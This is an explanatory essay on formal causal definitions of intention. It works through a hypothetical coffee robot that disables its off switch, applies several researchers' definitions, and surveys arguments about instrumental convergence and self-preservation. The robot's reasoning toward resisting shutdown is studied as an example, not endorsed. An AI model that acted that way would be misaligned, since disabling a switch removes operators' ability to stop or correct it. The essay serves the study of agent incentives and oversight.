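# Causal definitions of intention and instrumental goals, applied to avoiding shutdown

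## The question and the concepts it needs

Causal definitions of intention are formal accounts of what an agent is trying to bring about when it acts, based on diagrams of cause and effect with equations attached. AI researchers work on them partly because of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else. Staying switched on is the standard example. The definitions are meant to be used to determine whether a machine that keeps running against its operator's wishes is doing so on purpose.

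One robot cuts the wire to its off switch so that nobody can interrupt it before it finishes its task. Another robot tears the same wire loose with its elbow while reaching for a jar on a high shelf. An operator can no longer use the switch to stop either robot, but only the first robot disabled its switch intentionally. What fact about the robots makes this difference?

The state of the switch doesn't distinguish the two robots, because it is the same in both. Causation and benefit don't either, because each robot broke its own switch by its own movement, and each will now finish work that the operator might have cut short. Even foresight may not be enough to make the breakage intentional. If the second robot's planning software had predicted that the wire would tear, most people would still hesitate to say that the robot reached for the jar in order to break its switch.

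The remaining difference is why each robot moved as it did, which matters to whoever has to mend the wire. Moving the jar to a lower shelf would fix the problem with the second robot, but the first would still have the same reason to cut the wire. In their introduction to a series of essays on causality and AI, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues draw a similar contrast between an asteroid, which does not intend to harm anyone and will not resist redirection, and a misaligned agent, which might.

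In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose to find an agent's reasons by considering a hypothetical change to the world, without looking inside the agent's mind. Under their guarantee test, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, were that outcome also certain to follow from some other action, the other action would be just as good for the agent.

Their everyday example is Alice, who waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were guaranteed to grow just as well without her, staying indoors would be at least as good for her as watering, and she would stop. So she watered the plants with the intention of making them grow. Watering also wets the path, but she would keep watering even if the path were guaranteed to get wet, because the plants would still need the water. The test depends on what Alice cares about. If she waters mainly because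 she likes being in the garden, she would keep watering even if growth were guaranteed, so growth was not, on its own, her reason.

Such a test would fill a gap. Ward and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers tend to avoid the word "intention". One group defined lying by language models without reference to intent, arguing that nobody had clearly defined intent for such models.

### Variables, settings, policies and interventions

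The word "guarantee" does most of the work in the test, and making it exact takes a causal model. A very small one will do:

decision → running → coffee → utility

Each word in the chain names a variable, which is a question with a fixed list of possible answers. "Running", for example, has the answers yes and no. An outcome is the answer a variable takes on a particular occasion. An arrow means that the first variable directly influences the second, and a function gives the later variable's value from the values of the earlier ones.

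One variable, the utility, is a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. Another, the decision, is what the agent controls. The modeller doesn't specify a function for the decision. The agent supplies that function, called its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes beforehand.

All randomness comes from background facts that the agent does not control. A setting is one complete assignment of values to these facts, and each setting has a probability. Once the policy and the setting are fixed, every variable in the diagram has exactly one value. A policy's expected utility is the sum, over all settings, of the utility it yields in each setting multiplied by that setting's probability. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

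In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call the diagram, the background variables, their probabilities, and the functions together a structural causal influence model. They consider only models with a single decision, as do Ward and colleagues. The same model can describe the world either as it is or as the agent believes it to be. The second is usual for questions of intention, since people act on what they think will happen.

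An intervention replaces one of the model's functions from outside the model. The simplest kind replaces the function with a constant, so that "running" is yes whatever happens earlier in the chain. An intervention can affect only what comes later along the arrows, which Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate in *Causality* with a garden sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on today makes the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow by other means doesn't change whether the sprinkler is on today.

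When the model contains an agent, such as the sprinkler's owner, he can respond to an intervention on the grass only if he hears of it before he chooses his policy. An intervention late in the chain can therefore affect a decision at its start without any backward causation, because the agent already knows about it when he chooses. The guarantee test uses interventions in this way. Guaranteeing an outcome means fixing a variable at the value it would have had under the chosen policy, whatever the agent now does. The test is whether some other policy would then serve the agent as well.

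### The coffee robot

Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition with a coffee-fetching robot that has to find beans, work an espresso machine and avoid being switched off. A simpler version with invented numbers is easier to calculate with.

The robot must decide whether to disable its off switch before it knows whether the operator will press the off button. The operator presses it with probability 0.4. The robot keeps running unless the operator presses the button and the switch still works. If the robot keeps running, it makes the coffee, and otherwise there is no coffee. Coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility, and disabling the switch subtracts 1, whatever happens afterwards.

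So the diagram needs two arrows besides the chain above. One runs from the button to "running", and the other runs directly from the decision to utility and represents the cost. The two settings and two policies give four cases.

| Setting | Probability | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does not press | 0.6 | runs, coffee, utility 10 | runs, coffee, utility 9 |
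| Operator presses | 0.4 | stops, no coffee, utility 0 | runs, coffee, utility 9 |

Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Disabling it has an expected utility of 9, because it yields 9 in both settings. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore disable the switch, and with these utilities it would do so whenever the probability of a press is above 0.1.

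The difference between a policy and an action matters if the robot can see the button before acting. If it is fast enough, it could then follow the rule "disable the switch only if the operator is pressing". Under that policy, it loses utility by disabling the switch only when it has to, and its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. In the basic version, the robot sees nothing before acting, so its two possible policies are its two possible actions.

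### Why staying on is useful, and what that leaves open

The table would show the same pattern for any errand that the robot can complete only while running. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Its best-known statements are by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Instrumental convergence remains a central argument in the literature on AI risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives it as the principal reason to expect self-preservation goals in AI agents.

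Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, turns part of this idea into a proof. Suppose we know nothing about what an agent wants, so we draw its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. An agent that no longer exists can do nothing, so only one lottery over outcomes is open to it. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. Adding options never makes the best one worse, and for some utility functions it makes the best one strictly better. An agent with a randomly drawn utility function is therefore more likely than not to choose survival.

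The proof requires the longer menu to contain every option on the shorter one. Tarsney grants that real choices rarely if ever meet this condition, because most of them involve trade-offs. The coffee robot's choice doesn't meet it either, because once the robot has disabled the switch, it can no longer have the coffee without the downside of disabling the switch.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also bases the objection on costs, arguing that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many ends, but Gallow is not going to try to become one, given the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. The same distinction applies to the coffee robot. If the cost of disabling the switch rises from 1 to 5, disabling it yields 5 and leaving it alone yields 6, so the robot leaves it alone, even though running is exactly as useful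 for making coffee as it was before.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a different gap in the usual argument. That argument holds that self-preservation raises an agent's chance of achieving any of a wide range of goals, so agents with such a goal are likely to pursue self-preservation and hence to avoid shutdown. But an agent may have many goals. Even if staying on serves one of them, it may not serve the whole set, which might include respect for what people want. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad observes that money would serve many of our goals, but most of us would not rob a bank even if we could get away with it.

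The model can represent this too. Suppose the robot loses 10 whenever it keeps running after the operator has pressed the button. Disabling the switch now has an expected utility of 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 5, so leaving it alone is better again. The break-even penalty is 7.5. Below that, the robot would still disable the switch, even though it gives some weight to the operator's wishes. The outcome therefore depends largely on how strongly an agent holds its other goals, and Thorstad objects that the argument from convergence doesn't specify this.

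This form of the complaint does not apply to Tarsney's proof, because a utility function over final outcomes already includes everything the agent cares about. But the proof assumes that the agent's goals are drawn at random, and nobody builds a coffee robot that way. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task seems more likely to want that task done than to want any of the countless other things it might have wanted. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the convergence argument needs the idea of "promoting" a goal but has not resolved an older difficulty about what that means.

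If we only wanted to predict what agents will do, I would say that staying on is often useful to them, and that how often they will go out of their way to stay on depends on what they would have to give up and on their other goals.

 

Even if the strongest form of the convergence argument were sound, it would show only that continuing to run is useful to both robots, not that either of them broke its switch for that reason.

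### Which sense of intention

The word "intention" covers several things, and the guarantee test is about one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three guises of intention, following a division made at the start of Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). The first is intention for the future, as when someone intends to finish an article by the end of the month. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when the writer types in order to write an opening sentence. The third is intentional action, as when the writer types those words intentionally.

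Ward and colleagues define only the intention with which an agent acts. The other two kinds can occur without it. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, when they have not yet taken any action whose reason we could ask about. A robot that will disable its switch next week, but has done nothing about it yet, is in the same position, unless the modeller counts next week's act as part of the policy the robot has already chosen.

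Acting intentionally also differs from intending an outcome. In an example that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. On the encyclopedia's reading, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he pumps to get paid and neither intends nor desires their deaths.

The definitions also don't refer to consciousness. No variable in the coffee robot's diagram stands for awareness, or for a feeling of resolve as the robot reaches for the wire. Ward and colleagues call one version of the definition subjective, but they mean only that it depends on the agent's model of the world and its utility. A robot could satisfy the definition without being conscious, and if a conscious robot broke its switch by accident, its consciousness would not make the act intentional.

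## The first formal test: would the agent still act if the effect were guaranteed?

The guarantee test comes from psychological research on how people judge what someone else was trying to do. Much of that research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people find it reasonable to divert the trolley. They also tend to think that a bystander who does so is trying to save the five and not to kill the man, even though the bystander foresees both outcomes equally clearly.

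### Trolleys and influence diagrams

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model built to predict such judgements. It represents the bystander's choice as an influence diagram, with the same kinds of parts as the coffee robot's model. Saving the five adds 5 to the bystander's utility, and the man's death subtracts 1.

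Their procedure starts from the policy with the highest expected utility, which here is to throw the switch. It then picks the "best foreseen outcome" of that policy, the complete course of events with the largest product of utility and probability. Finally, it removes parts of the diagram and recalculates the best policy. The bystander intends a group of foreseen outcomes if removing the group would change his best policy but removing any smaller part of it would not.

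If we remove the man on the side track, the bystander still throws the switch, so the man's death is a side effect. If we remove the five, the bystander doesn't throw it, because that would only kill the man. The bystander therefore intends to save the five.

An intention of this kind can include later steps in a plan. In one trolley case, the main track holds one person and the side track holds five, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but under the model, someone who throws it also intends to throw the second switch and save all six.

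To compare the model with human judgement, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people, recruited online, about Hank, a man who had thrown the switch. The story had 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether Hank's act was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track.

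An observer doesn't know what Hank wants, so the model samples many possible Hanks at random, most of whom don't want anyone dead, and computes what each would do and intend. It then discards those who would not have thrown the switch. The model's prediction is the share of the remaining Hanks who intend a death.

In every version, participants were more inclined to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They were most inclined to say he acted to kill when throwing the switch saved no lives on balance, or when his brother was on the side track. The model had five adjustable parameters, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the averaged answers.

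That is a close fit, but I don't think we learn much from it about the removal step. In all 11 versions, the only thing the deaths on the side track cause in the diagram is a gain or loss for Hank. He can intend them only if he wants them, so the experiment mostly tests how people guess what he wants. The removal step matters more when a death is a means to saving the others. For those cases, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on published findings and predicted only which act people would judge more harshly.

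The procedure also has two gaps that show up in the coffee robot example. First, Ashton (2021) points out in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* that "removing" a variable is ambiguous. Deleting "running" from the robot's diagram could mean that the robot is bound to run or that it is bound to stop. If it is bound to run, leaving the switch alone yields 10 and disabling it yields 9. If it is bound to stop, leaving the switch alone yields 0 and disabling it yields −1. The robot no longer has a reason to touch the switch in either case, but a definition should still specify which one it means.

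The procedure's other gap is that it relies on a single foreseen outcome. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose this approach because efficient planning programs consider only likely events and replan when something else happens. For a robot that disables its switch, the best foreseen outcome is that the operator never presses the button (9 × 0.6 = 5.4, against 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 if the operator does press it). In that outcome, disabling the switch only lowers the robot's utility. The robot disables it entirely because the operator might press the button, and the procedure leaves that case out.

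### Intending to affect a variable

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) closed both gaps by holding variables at particular values instead of removing them, and by averaging over all settings. They aimed to define two ingredients of moral responsibility for use by machines as well as people.

This account defines intending an action separately from intending its effects. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility. The coffee robot therefore intends to disable its switch, because doing so has an expected utility of 9, compared with 6 for the alternative. Someone having an epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because they have no alternative.

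The same rule has to cover the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a climber who realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that he had no alternative at that moment. This gives the right answer, that he did not let go intentionally, but only because the modeller has already decided which movements count as choices.

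Their definition of an intended effect starts from the idea that the agent intended an effect if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that effect. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of the action a. Let EU(a′, O ← a) be the expected utility of a different action a′ when, in every setting, an intervention gives the variables in the set O the values they would have had under a. Let REF(a) be the reference set of alternatives with which we compare a.

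Their Definition 4.4 then says that an agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if and only if there is a set O′, containing everything in O and possibly more, such that:

(a) EU(a) ≤ the maximum, over all a′ in REF(a), of EU(a′, O′ ← a); and

(b) for every strict subset O* of O′, EU(a) > the maximum, over all a′ in REF(a), of EU(a′, O* ← a).

Condition (a) means that if the variables in O′ were guaranteed to turn out as they would under a, some alternative would be at least as good as a, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a. Condition (b) means that (a) fails if any variables are removed from O′.

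Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a story about Louis to explain why the larger set O′ and minimality are needed. Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. To complete the numbers, suppose the bomb is sure to kill both diners, and Louis puts his chance of jail at one in ten if he plants it and zero if he doesn't. Planting the bomb then has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80.

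In a second version of the story, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb is again worth 80. The table shows what he can expect if he plants no bomb but an intervention guarantees one or both deaths.

| Guaranteed without the bomb | No bomb, Louis wants only Rufus dead | No bomb, Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
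| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

Suppose Louis wants only Rufus dead. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would not plant the bomb, because doing nothing would be worth 100 and planting it only 80. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella's death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 0, so he would still plant the bomb.

But the pair of deaths also satisfies (a), because 100 is still more than 80. Without (b), we would have to say that Louis intended to affect whether Sibella dies, along with whether the crockery breaks and anything else we added to the set. Minimality rules this out because Sibella's death can be dropped from the pair without changing the result, so it isn't in any minimal set.

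When Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, guaranteeing one death would not stop him from planting the bomb. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack that afternoon, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, because planting it is worth 80 and doing nothing is worth 50. The same holds with the names reversed. If we could guarantee only one variable at a time, we would conclude that he intended to kill nobody. Definition 4.4 avoids this by letting us guarantee both deaths together. Doing nothing is then worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb. He would plant it if we dropped either death from the guarantee, so he intends to affect both.

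Kleiman-Weiner (2018) argues in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* that this complication is the normal case, because people often have several reasons for what they do. Events with two causes, each sufficient on its own, are usually found only in contrived examples.

The chance of jail determines whether guaranteeing one death would be enough to stop Louis or both would have to be guaranteed. If he put that chance at three in ten, planting the bomb would be worth only 40, and guaranteeing either death alone would stop him. Each death would then form a minimal set by itself, and he would still intend to affect both.

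Condition (a) uses "at most" rather than "less than", which matters if the coffee robot can disable its switch without penalty. Disabling the switch would then yield 10, and leaving it alone with running guaranteed would also yield 10. If (a) required the alternative to be strictly better, a robot that disabled its switch would not count as intending to affect whether it runs. The 2015 model avoids the same result by attaching a small penalty to any departure from the default action.

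The reference set must also exclude a itself, because doing a with its own effects guaranteed is the same as doing a. If a were in the reference set, condition (a) would hold even with nothing guaranteed, so no nonempty set of variables could be minimal. It is harder to decide which other actions belong in the reference set, and the test's result can depend on that choice.

The empty set is a strict subset of every O′ that contains a variable, so (b) also requires a to be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set when nothing is guaranteed. If disabling the switch carried a penalty of 4, both of the coffee robot's actions would yield 6. Under this definition, a robot that broke the tie with a coin toss and disabled the switch would not intend to affect any variable by doing so.

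### The coffee robot's first result

Because the coffee robot has only two actions, its reference set for disabling the switch contains just one alternative, leaving the switch alone. To test a side effect, suppose that cutting the wire makes a loud snap and that nothing else depends on the snap.

With nothing guaranteed, disabling the switch yields 9 and leaving it alone yields 6. The robot runs in both settings under its chosen action, disabling the switch, so guaranteeing that effect keeps it running in both settings whatever it does. If it then leaves the switch alone, it makes the coffee even when the operator presses the button, and it avoids the deduction of 1 for disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone therefore yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

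| Guaranteed | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 |
| Running | 10 | 9 |
| The snap | 6 | 9 |
| Running and the snap | 10 | 9 |

Running satisfies (a) because 10 is at least 9. It also satisfies (b), because the only strict subset is the empty set, which gives 6. The robot therefore intends to affect whether it keeps running. Guaranteeing coffee instead of running would also give 10, so the robot intends to affect the coffee as well.

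If the snap were guaranteed, leaving the switch alone would still yield 6, so the robot would still cut the wire. The snap and running together satisfy (a), but so does running alone. The same holds for any larger set containing the snap, because nothing in the model depends on the snap and we can drop it without changing any number. The snap is therefore a side effect, even though it is as certain to follow from cutting the wire as running is.

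This calculation uses a situation that cannot occur in the unmodified model, in which the operator presses the button, the switch works, and the robot keeps running. The robot's utility in that situation is easy to calculate, because it depends only on whether there is coffee and whether the robot disabled the switch.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, however, assign utilities to complete worlds, so every such combination needs a value. Ashton finds this troubling. In Ashton's example, a man blows up his own plane for the insurance money, and the test requires a value for what the payout would be worth to him without the explosion. Ashton thinks influence diagrams handle this more naturally because they attach utility to particular variables.

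The test trivially implies that any agent that strictly prefers its chosen action intends to affect its own utility, because if its utility were guaranteed at the level that action would bring, no alternative would be worse. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the test to models with several agents, gives the example of a robot that would have no incentive to patrol if its utility were fixed at the values it gets from patrolling. The test is therefore informative only about variables that come before utility.

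### From a variable to one of its values

The robot can intend to affect whether it keeps running without intending to keep running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why the difference matters with the case of a doctor whose patient has lung cancer. The only treatment that might save the patient is dangerous surgery to remove part of the lung. The doctor operates, and the patient dies.

Suppose that the patient would certainly die without the operation, that the operation cures three patients in ten, and that the doctor values a cure at 100 and the trouble of operating at −1. Operating has an expected utility of 30 − 1 = 29, and not operating has an expected utility of 0. Now suppose that, even if the doctor doesn't operate, the patient's outcome is guaranteed to be whatever it would have been with surgery. Not operating then has an expected utility of 30, which is more than 29, so the doctor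 would not operate.

So the doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives. But the patient died, and nobody would say the doctor intended that. Definition 4.4 identifies only the variable the doctor intended to affect, so we still need to know which value the doctor intended it to take.

Definition 4.8 supplies this. An agent intends to bring about the value o of a variable O by doing a if and only if:

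(a) the agent intends to affect O by doing a;

(b) in at least one setting with positive probability, a leads to O = o; and

(c) fixing O in every setting at any other value that a might lead to would not give the agent a higher expected utility.

The doctor's surgery might lead to a cure or a death. A certain cure would be worth 100 − 1 = 99 and a certain death −1, so the doctor intended a cure when he began operating, even though death was more likely and the patient died. The definition doesn't require the intended outcome to happen, and Ashton notes that the law treats failed attempts at a crime the same way.

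The coffee robot intends to affect "running", and disabling the switch leads to the value "yes" in both settings. There is no other value to compare, so (c) holds automatically. The robot therefore intends to bring about its own continued running.

The comparison in (c) matters if the robot's wire cutters are unreliable. Suppose they work four times in five, and the robot loses 1 for trying whether or not they work. Trying to disable the switch is then worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × −1) = 8.2. The robot keeps running with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so leaving the switch alone with the same pattern of running guaranteed is worth 9.2. The robot therefore still intends to affect whether it runs. Its attempt could now end with it running or stopped. Being certain to run would be worth 9 to it and being certain to stop would be worth −1, so it intends to keep running, even when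 the cutters fail and the operator stops it.

Choosing the best possible value is a crude way to find the intended one. It can select an outcome the agent had no power over, so Ward and colleagues later replaced it.

### Intending and hoping

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think Definition 4.8 matches ordinary use of "intends" when an action is certain, or nearly certain, to have its effect. But when the effect is a matter of chance, people often say "hopes" instead. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5,000,000, and it would be odd to say they intend to. A doctor who performs an operation with a 30 per cent chance of complete remission hopes to cure the patient.

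Hoping also seems to cover more than the best result. The person with the lottery ticket might be happy with any prize above $10,000, and the doctor might be happy with a ten-year remission. Under (c), an outcome can qualify only if no other possible outcome is better.

The coffee robot could be in the same position. If its cutters work with probability s, trying to disable the switch is worth 5 + 4s, so the robot will try whenever s is above 0.25. At s = 0.3, trying is worth 6.2, but leaving the switch alone would be worth 7.2 if the same pattern of running were guaranteed. Under the definition, the robot therefore intends to keep running, just as it did with perfect cutters, although many English speakers would say that it merely hopes to.

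I don't think this counts against the definition here. An operator who finds the robot sawing at a wire wants to know why it is sawing, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the saw is to work. Similarly, Ashton explains that under the legal concept of direct intention, an unlikely result is no less intentional than a nearly certain one.

### What the test costs to run

Checking a variable by hand is easy with two actions and four variables, but the work grows quickly as variables are added. To show that an agent intends to affect something, we have to find a set of variables that satisfies (a) and then show that none of its strict subsets does. A model with 20 variables has more than a million sets to consider.

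Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends to bring about an outcome is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which would make it one of the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class have the form "is there a choice such that, whatever the reply, some condition holds?", and computer scientists believe that the hardest of them have no fast general method. Deciding whether one event caused another, under Halpern's definition of causation, is known to be this hard. Deciding whether the agent intended the action itself is much easier, because it only requires comparing expected utilities.

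They expect the practical problem to be milder, because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent at once. If no minimal set has more than three members, a model with 20 variables has only 1,350 candidate sets, and that number grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables.

Getting the inputs may be harder than doing the search, because the test needs a probability for every setting and a utility for every world. We could make these numbers up for the coffee robot, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents don't have a complete list of either. They also doubt that maximising expected utility is always the right decision rule.

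## Which outcomes are intended, and in which circumstances

Under Definition 4.8, the intended value of a variable is the best value that the agent's action might lead to. This gives the wrong answer when the best value comes about by luck. Ward and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends videos.

The user is equally likely to be in the mood for comedy or drama, and the recommender observes which. It can offer a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their mood, and the recommender's utility depends on whether they watch. But sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, and the recommender then gets a high reward whatever it offered.

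Suppose that a user who is awake watches a suitable video for one hour and an unsuitable one not at all. The user falls asleep one time in ten, and the app then plays for eight hours. The recommender's utility is the number of hours played. If it shows everyone addictive videos, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. If it shows people the opposite of what they feel like watching, its expected utility is only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, all from users who fall asleep.

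If the viewing time that addictive videos would bring is guaranteed, showing unsuitable videos is also worth 1.7. Under Definition 4.4, the recommender therefore intends to affect viewing time. Its policy might lead the user to watch for one hour or for eight, and eight is better, so under Definition 4.8 it intends the eight-hour outcome but not the one-hour outcome.

This is backwards, because the recommender can't send anyone to sleep, and it shows addictive videos only to get the hour of waking viewing. Ward and colleagues identify two flaws in Definition 4.8: an agent can intend an outcome it can't influence, and it can fail to intend the outcome it acted for.

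The coffee robot shows a milder form of the first flaw. None of the conditions in Definition 4.8 depends on which setting the robot is actually in, so the robot intends to keep running whether or not the operator presses the button. But if the operator doesn't press it, the robot would have kept running anyway.

### Guarantees that apply only in some settings

Ward and colleagues build their replacement definition in stages. Their Definition 1 applies the guarantee test to a single outcome, as in the story of Alice and her plants. Definition 2 allows for several reasons at once, using minimal sets much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but she would not give for any one of these benefits alone.

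Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 7, so donating is worth 5. If we guarantee one benefit, keeping the money is worth 4, and she still donates. If we guarantee two, keeping the money is worth 8, and she stops. Any two of the benefits therefore form a minimal set, and since each benefit belongs to some such pair, she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but the signup belongs to no minimal set, so she does not intend it.

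Definition 3 specifies the settings in which an agent intends an outcome. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy wants its submarines to sail into a minefield, which may lie to the east or to the west, and sends them a false signal directing them towards it. When the signal arrives, the spy intentionally sends them east in settings where the mines are in the east, and west in settings where they are in the west. It would make little sense to ask which direction the spy intends overall. In some settings the signal never arrives, and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it then hits a mine, the spy is pleased but did not intentionally cause this.

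Stating this exactly requires a guarantee that applies only in some settings, which Ward and colleagues call a contextual intervention (Definition 5). It combines an ordinary intervention on a variable with a set of settings. The intervention fixes the variable's value in those settings, and the variable's usual function determines it everywhere else. For example, one might keep the coffee robot running if the operator presses the button and otherwise change nothing. A contextual intervention may depend on any background fact, including facts with no direct influence on the variable in the original diagram.

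Definition 6 uses a structural causal influence model (Definition 4) to represent what the agent believes. Let π be the agent's policy and REF(π) the reference set of policies it could have followed instead. Let EU(π′, Y ← π in W) be the expected utility of another policy π′ when each variable in Y is guaranteed, in its own set of settings, to take the value it would have had under π. W is the collection of these sets.

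The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables in O in setting e if:

(1) there is a set Y, containing everything in O and possibly more, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that e is among the settings for every variable in O;

(2) for some alternative π′ in REF(π), EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, Y ← π in W); and

(3) the inequality in (2) fails if we remove any variables from Y, or any settings from the set belonging to one of its variables.

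Condition (2) is the first condition of Definition 4.4, with policies in place of actions and each guarantee limited to its own settings. Condition (3) still requires the variables to be minimal, and now requires the same of the settings.

Guaranteeing eight hours of viewing when the user is asleep changes nothing, because the app plays for eight hours anyway. Guaranteeing an hour of viewing whenever the user is awake raises the alternative's value from 0.8 to 1.7, just enough to match the recommender's chosen policy. So the recommender intentionally causes the hour of viewing when the user is awake, but not the eight hours when the user is asleep.

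Definition 6 also removes the need to identify the best outcome. In the doctor example, surgery cures three patients in ten, operating is worth 29, and not operating is worth 0. If the surgical outcome is guaranteed only in the settings where surgery would succeed, not operating is worth 30, more than operating, so the doctor intends the cure in those settings. In the settings where surgery would fail, the guaranteed outcome is death, which would also have happened without surgery. Guaranteeing it changes nothing, so we can drop those settings, and the doctor does not intend the death.

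### The coffee robot, one setting at a time

Ward and colleagues conclude that if the coffee robot in their example succeeds, it has resisted shutdown intentionally, in the same sense that it intentionally got the beans and worked the espresso machine. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

They offer this as a case of means-end consistency, which Ashton requires of any definition of intent used on algorithms. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton explains that someone who directly intends a result also intends the intermediate results necessary for it. An English court applied the idea in 1960 to a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he meant to do afterwards.

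The example leaves out the uncertainty about whether anyone will try to switch the robot off. It lists resistance as a necessary step, but resistance is necessary only if someone does try. Our simpler robot has to decide whether to disable its switch before it knows this. Disabling the switch is worth 9, so we need to find the smallest guarantee that raises the value of leaving it alone to at least 9.

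| Settings in which we guarantee running | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 |
| Only if the operator does not press | 6 | 9 |
| Only if the operator presses | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 9 |

The set of settings in the third row satisfies the inequality, and no smaller set does. The fourth row also satisfies it, but we can remove the setting where the operator doesn't press the button and still get 10. The robot therefore intentionally keeps itself running if and only if the operator presses the button.

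This is more precise than the verdict under Definition 4.8, but it has an awkward consequence if we add a variable for the state of the switch, between the decision and "running", and keep the penalty of 1 on the robot's own act of cutting. If we guarantee a disabled switch only when the operator presses the button, leaving the switch alone is again worth 10. If we guarantee it only when the operator doesn't press, leaving it alone is still worth 6. So on a day when the operator doesn't press, Definition 6 implies that the robot has not intentionally disabled its switch, even though it cut the wire so that the button couldn't stop it.

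The law has a similar puzzle, called conditional intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes Holloway v. United States, in which an accused carjacker argued that he had no intent to kill, because the threat was to kill the car's occupants only if they refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, though other courts have accepted similar ones for some crimes.

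Definition 6 specifies which outcomes the agent intends in every setting, including those that never came about. The full list shows what the agent was prepared to do and why. If we applied the definition only to what actually happened, we would judge the carjacker too leniently when his victim handed over the keys. Anyone judging the robot should likewise look at the whole list, which includes staying on despite a button press, even if no press occurred.

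The puzzle disappears if the robot can see the button before it acts. Its best policy is then to disable the switch only if the operator is pressing the button, which is worth 9.6. If running were guaranteed in the setting with a press, never disabling the switch would again be worth 10. This robot therefore disables the switch only in the setting where it intends to.

### No intention without causation

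Ward and colleagues state in Theorem 7 that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An "actual cause" is what brought about an event on a particular occasion. Halpern's definition refines the idea that the event would not have happened without the cause.

The refinement is needed for cases like this one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't, so the bottle would have shattered anyway, but Suzy's throw still shattered it. Halpern's definition handles this by letting us hold other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause.

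The proof of Theorem 7 relies on minimality. Suppose that the robot intentionally keeps itself running when the operator presses, but would also have kept running in that setting under the alternative policy. Guaranteeing that it keeps running there would then change nothing, so we could drop the setting from the set. But condition (3) rules out any set from which we can drop something. The alternative policy must therefore lead to a different outcome in that setting, so the robot's decision affects whether it keeps running.

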